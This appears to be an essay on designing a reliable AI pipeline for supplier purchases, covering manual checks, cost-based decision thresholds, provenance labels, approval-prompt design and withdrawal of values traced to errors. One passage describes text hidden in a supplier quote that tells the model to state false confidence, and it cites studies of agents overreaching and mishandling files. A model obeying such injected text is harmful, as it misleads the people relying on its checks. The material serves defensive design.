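Suppose the company can afford one manual check per purchase. Without any checks, and with independent errors, the chance that all three model steps are right is 90.3%. The company could proceed as follows:

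1. Replace model steps that ordinary code can do. Comparing €42,000 with €50,000 doesn't require a model.
2. Add cheap checks that use evidence from outside the quote. The buyer asked for 1,000 units, so code can compare the extracted quantity with that request.
3. Put the manual check on the price, right after extraction. At that point the price is still a single number that anyone can find on the scan, and everything later depends on it. *AgentAsk* (2025) also recommends verifying source values at the handoff. The employee should type in the price without seeing the model's answer, because someone who expects €42 may read the faint digit as a 4 too.
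4. Let the program act on the result. If the two prices differ and the employee confirms €92, the program stores it as a new version, recomputes the total and logs the evidence. It clears only the mark for misreading, and the price stays labelled as coming from the supplier.
5. Check again in code just before the order. The ordering tool should confirm that the total comes from the verified version of the price and that the part number and quantity match the buyer's request. If anything differs, it should refuse the order.

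If the quantity check catches every misreading and the manual check catches 90% of them, the chance that all the steps are right rises as follows:

| Measures in place | All steps right |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
| Code compares the total with the budget | 93.1% |
| Code also checks the quantity | 95.0% |
| An employee also checks the price | 99.5% |

If the company made no other changes, the manual check would raise the starting figure to 94.6% when used on the price, 92.8% on the budget comparison and 92.0% on the quantity. A different pipeline may have its highest error rate elsewhere, so the company should measure each step before deciding where to check. If the pipeline saves prices for later purchases, the company has to check them before saving them, as Singh and Pawar advise, because otherwise every later session could reuse the error.

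At first, new rules should only record what they would have blocked, as Elina also recommends. The company can run them on the 200 old quotes from the calibration test and fix any that flag correct prices before letting the rules stop an order.

The 90% catch rate for the manual check is an assumption. The real rate will probably be lower for faint scans, where the model makes most of its mistakes. If the employee can't read the digit either, the company should ask the supplier for the price or for an electronic copy of the quote.

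## Deciding whether to act on a marked value

No check can guarantee that an order is right, so the pipeline needs a rule for how reliable a value must be before acting on it. The required reliability depends on the action, because a wrong order does far more harm than a wrong draft.

### The threshold for an order and for a draft

Suppose a right order gains the company *G*, a wrong one costs it *L*, and not ordering changes nothing. If the order is right with probability *r*, the company can expect to gain

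*rG* − (1 − *r*)*L*

This is positive when

*r* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

The rule is a case of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, a general principle that Elkan (2001) sets out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. The version with an option to do nothing comes from Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) uses a gain of 1 and a loss of *λ*, which gives a threshold of *λ*/(1 + *λ*). The threshold depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, and the rule is optimal only if the probability is calibrated.

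In the purchase, suppose a right order gains €2,000 and a wrong one loses €30,000. The threshold is then 30,000/32,000, or 0.9375, and each percentage point of reliability changes the average result by €320. The earlier estimate of 0.903, which assumes independent errors, is below the threshold, and ordering would lose about €1,100 on average. If the errors overlap as much as possible, the reliability is 0.95 and ordering would gain €400 on average. The company doesn't know how much the errors overlap, so it can't tell whether ordering would make or lose money on average.

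Testing the whole pipeline on the 200 old quotes probably wouldn't show whether its accuracy is above the threshold. Even if 190 of the 200 recommendations were right, the 95% confidence interval would run from 91% to 97%, and the threshold falls within that range.

The estimate of 0.903 is also cautious because it counts misreadings as errors even when they don't change the decision. Ordering is worthwhile if fewer than 6.25% of orders are wrong in a way that costs €30,000. About 9.7% of runs contain some error, so the company could order without a check if it knew that fewer than about two thirds of those errors led to a wrong order. That may well be true of accidental misreadings, but someone would have to measure it.

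Now suppose the pipeline only drafts the order for a buyer to review, and a wrong draft wastes €200 of work. If a right draft leads to the same €2,000 gain, the threshold is 200/2,200, or 0.09. This overstates the draft's value by crediting it with the whole purchase. But even if a right draft saves only €50 of typing, the threshold is 200/250, or 0.80, and 0.903 is still above it. The pipeline can therefore use the same marked total in a draft, but not in an order.

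Lin and colleagues add that the options, their costs and the chance of recovery can all change during an agent's run. Abandoning an order costs nothing before the tool sends it, and cancelling it may be cheap for a day afterwards. If cancelling costs €500 and the company is certain to notice an error in time, the threshold drops to 0.20. But a right to cancel doesn't lower the loss if nobody checks the order before the deadline.

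Ordinary code, rather than the model, should apply the rule for acting on a marked value. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) let models choose between answering and abstaining, and varied the penalty for wrong answers. Always abstaining would have scored zero, but on hard questions the models' scores fell well below that as the penalty rose.

### What a check is worth

For €20, an employee can type in the price from the scan, and the program can correct the recorded price if the two differ. If this catches 98% of misreadings, the price is right 99.9% of the time. The table shows the effect under different assumptions about how errors overlap.

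| Overlap of errors | All steps right, no check | Expected result | All steps right, price checked | Expected result after paying €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.900 | −€1,200 | 0.949 | +€350 |
| Independent | 0.903 | −€1,100 | 0.950 | +€370 |
| As much as possible | 0.950 | +€400 | 0.970 | +€1,020 |

With independent errors, the check turns an expected loss of about €1,100 into a gain of about €370. The company should pay at most about €390 for the check, rather than the whole difference, because without it the company would not order. The check also makes ordering worthwhile in every row, so the company no longer has to know how the errors overlap. The true gain is somewhat lower, since some corrected prices will be over budget and lead to no order.

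The option of asking someone also raises the threshold for acting without asking. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, derive this for voice assistants. If a question costs *κ* and its answer removes all doubt, acting at once is better only when

*r* ≥ 1 − *κ* / (*G* + *L*)

If asking a question cost €20, the purchase would need a reliability of 0.9994 to go ahead without asking. In the paper's own example, a correct action gains 1 and asking a question subtracts 0.3. To go ahead without asking, an action that loses 1 when wrong needs a reliability of 0.85, and one that loses 10 needs 0.97. The same evidence can therefore justify reading out the weather but not placing an order.

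*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for deciding when to use an imperfect test. If the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, a doctor should neither test nor treat, and if it is above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Suppose the price is the only doubtful value in the purchase, the employee passes 2% of wrong prices and 99% of right ones, and the company doesn't order if the check fails. The thresholds for the probability that the price is right are then 24% and 99.86%. Below 24%, even a checked order isn't worth €20. The extraction model's 95% lies between the two thresholds, so the company should check.

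### A hard label and a graded estimate

These calculations cover accidental errors but not manipulation, because error rates from ordinary quotes don't apply to manipulation. A pipeline can handle both by keeping two marks beside each value.

Each value carries two marks. The first is a hard label for possible manipulation, which the program sets according to where the value came from and only an endorsement can clear. The second is a calibrated estimate of how likely the value is to be right if nobody has interfered. The estimate may stop an action that the label allows, but it must never permit one that the label forbids. For example, if a supplier prints a false price in large, clear type, the estimate will rightly be high because the model reads the price correctly.

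If the system refused every action based on a labeled value, it would refuse every purchase that starts from a supplier's quote. Zhong and colleagues give a similar example, in which a user asks an agent to look up a cake recipe and buy any special ingredients. The shopping list has to come from an untrusted web page, so Zhong and colleagues let the user decide whether to allow the purchase. The company could also compare the quoted price with a signed contract.

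| Hard label | Estimate for the order | What the pipeline does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Above 0.9375 | Places the order | Price from the company's own contract database |
| Clear | Below 0.9375 | Asks an employee to read the original | Faint scan of an internal price sheet |
| Set | Above 0.9375 | Compares the price with the contract or asks the buyer | Sharp scan of a supplier's quote |
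| Set | Below 0.9375 | Has the scan read again first, then does the same | Faint scan of a supplier's quote |

In the last row, if the checks are done in the wrong order, the buyer might approve a price that isn't on the quote. In all four cases, a draft can go ahead as long as it stays inside the company and keeps both marks. If somebody turns the draft into an order, the ordering tool checks the marks again.

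A company can begin with a few classes of action, which is simpler than giving every source a label and a calibration test and every tool a policy and a threshold. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that sorts actions by how easily someone can undo them and how much damage they can do. It blocks some actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. The exact form of the rule may not matter much. Latif and colleagues compared several well-tuned rules on recorded speech and found no clear difference between them. With a separate rule, the voice agent acted on 7% to 10% of overheard remarks, down from 41%, and still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, assuming that its clarifying questions succeeded.

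A second objection is that the euro figures are guesses, so a threshold of 0.9375 looks more precise than it is. The company can address this by working out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. If errors are independent, checking the price and then ordering is the best option as long as a wrong order costs less than about €37,000. The company therefore needs to know only whether a wrong order would cost more or less than that. If it can't tell, it should also check the quantity or do without the order.

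The graded estimate can also be manipulated. Text hidden in a quote could tell the model to state 99% confidence, though the hard label prevents this from harming the order. The text could also lower the model's confidence in every quote, so that buyers have to review them all. Confidence scores also can't flag errors that the model makes confidently. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a model that sorts tools by consequence so that a program can apply a user's rules. When a rule forbade a type of action, the system let through 14% of the tools it should have blocked. Sending the model's low-confidence answers to the user reduced this only to 11%.

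### Asking a person

Several of these outcomes end with a question to a buyer, so the design depends on how well the buyer answers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how those answers depend on what the person sees. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent builds a file from raw invoice rows and asks for permission to send it. The recipient and file name look fine, and only the file's history shows the problem.

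Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each person used one of four designs.

| What the person saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
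| The same facts, linked to the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from showing the evidence. The further gain from linking it is uncertain. The adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval includes zero. For violations that depended on several steps, the last two designs did equally badly, with 7 of 30 unsafe requests approved under each.

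Even with the best design, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. If the buyer missed the same share of misread prices, the price would be right about 98.8% of the time and the order would roughly break even. With the short description, the company should not order. Spotting a forbidden file is a different task from spotting a wrong digit, so these figures are only a warning. Still, they suggest that having someone type in the price is safer than asking for approval.

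After that step, a request for approval could look like this:

```
You asked for:     1,000 units of P-117 if they cost at most €50,000
This will send:    an order for 1,000 units of P-117
Total:             €42,000 = 1,000 × €42
Price comes from:  the supplier's quote            [open scan]
Not yet checked:   whether €42 matches the contract
If wrong:          free to cancel until 17:00 tomorrow
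```

The program should fill this in from its own records, because an agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake. Microsoft also recommends highlighting where untrusted data came from. The "not yet checked" line follows Hossain and colleagues, whose system reports missing evidence as "unknown" instead of treating it as safe or as a violation. The last line is based on *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, which suggests that permission requests should show whether the user can undo the action.

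Practitioners in that study said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval. Some of these users accepted the risk because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests per session.

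Asking people less often doesn't necessarily lead to better answers. In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. One group decided on every action. Another first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the rules group approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided on everything. The rules group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. The comparison isn't fully randomised, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only. An 11-minute session also can't show what happens after months of requests.

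A safer way to reduce requests is to remove those whose answer couldn't change the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its coding agent asked 84% less often when it could act freely inside an isolated environment. In the purchase, the pipeline can read quotes and write drafts without asking, then ask once before placing the order.

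Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate when an agent on a long task should ask for a check by weighing the time each check takes against the time a person would need to find an error later and have the agent redo the work. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task reduced completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% preferred them. The model counts only time, so it can't be used to decide whether an irreversible order needs a check.

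### Withdrawing what came from an error

Suppose the pipeline uses a price of €42 in a total, a recommendation and a note for later purchases, and the company then discovers that the price was €92. The provenance record links each of these to the price, so a program can follow the links from the price to all three. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) tracks dependencies between statements in a conversation and follows them in this way without calling a model, in time proportional to the size of the record.

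The precedent is the truth maintenance system, a kind of program from early AI research. The one Doyle described in 1979 records a justification for each belief, and when a justification fails, it relabels the beliefs that depended on it (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *PACMI*). A belief with another valid justification stays. De Kleer's 1986 version instead labels each belief with the sets of assumptions that would support it. In the earlier example, where either the contract or the register could establish the supplier's approval, the order's label would be {price, contract} and {price, register}, matching the two terms of the formula *pa* + *pb*.

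A withdrawn value should stay in the record, as a superseded price does. *PACMI* applies truth maintenance to agents' memories and gives each record one of four states: active, needs verification, historical only, or superseded. After the supplier's new quote for €95, the total would be marked "needs verification" and the recommendation "historical only". The misread €42 is different because it was never the price. *PACMI*'s software has another state that keeps a record out of all searches, but the paper's tests didn't cover that state.

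Those tests used 300 questions about 100 invented cases. Without the step that follows dependencies, wrong answers rose from 3 to 11, a difference that could be due to chance. The benchmark also supplied the correct links, which a real pipeline has to record for itself. *Keep Your Receipts* (2026) likewise describes passing on a withdrawal as a solved problem in truth maintenance generally, provided that the justifications are correct.

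A list of everything a model read only approximates what its answer depended on, as *MemShift* (2026) notes. If a price turns out to be wrong, withdrawing every output linked to it would also withdraw outputs that never used it. *TRACE* (2026) therefore treats each link as a hypothesis and has a second model check whether the old statement conflicts with the new evidence. *Keep Your Receipts* replays the original step with only the remaining evidence to see whether it still produces the same result.

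Withdrawal is also necessary when nobody made a mistake. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026) covers notes that were accurate when an agent saved them but became unsafe because something else changed. For example, a note that a supplier accepts cancellations within a day may be correct until the contract ends. A trust label or reliability estimate from the day the note was written would not reveal that change, so the note needs a link to the contract.

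The program can't use lineage to correct effects outside the company's systems. Once the tool has sent an order, changing the order's status in the company's database doesn't change anything at the supplier, which may already have cut the parts. A buyer who read the recommendation may also have told others about it. The program should therefore store, with every action that leaves the company, who received it, what would make up for it, and the deadline for doing so. When the price turns out to be wrong, the program can list the orders that somebody has to cancel and the people who need a correction. Cancelling is a new action with its own cost, and if the deadline has passed, the company has to negotiate with the supplier or bear the loss.
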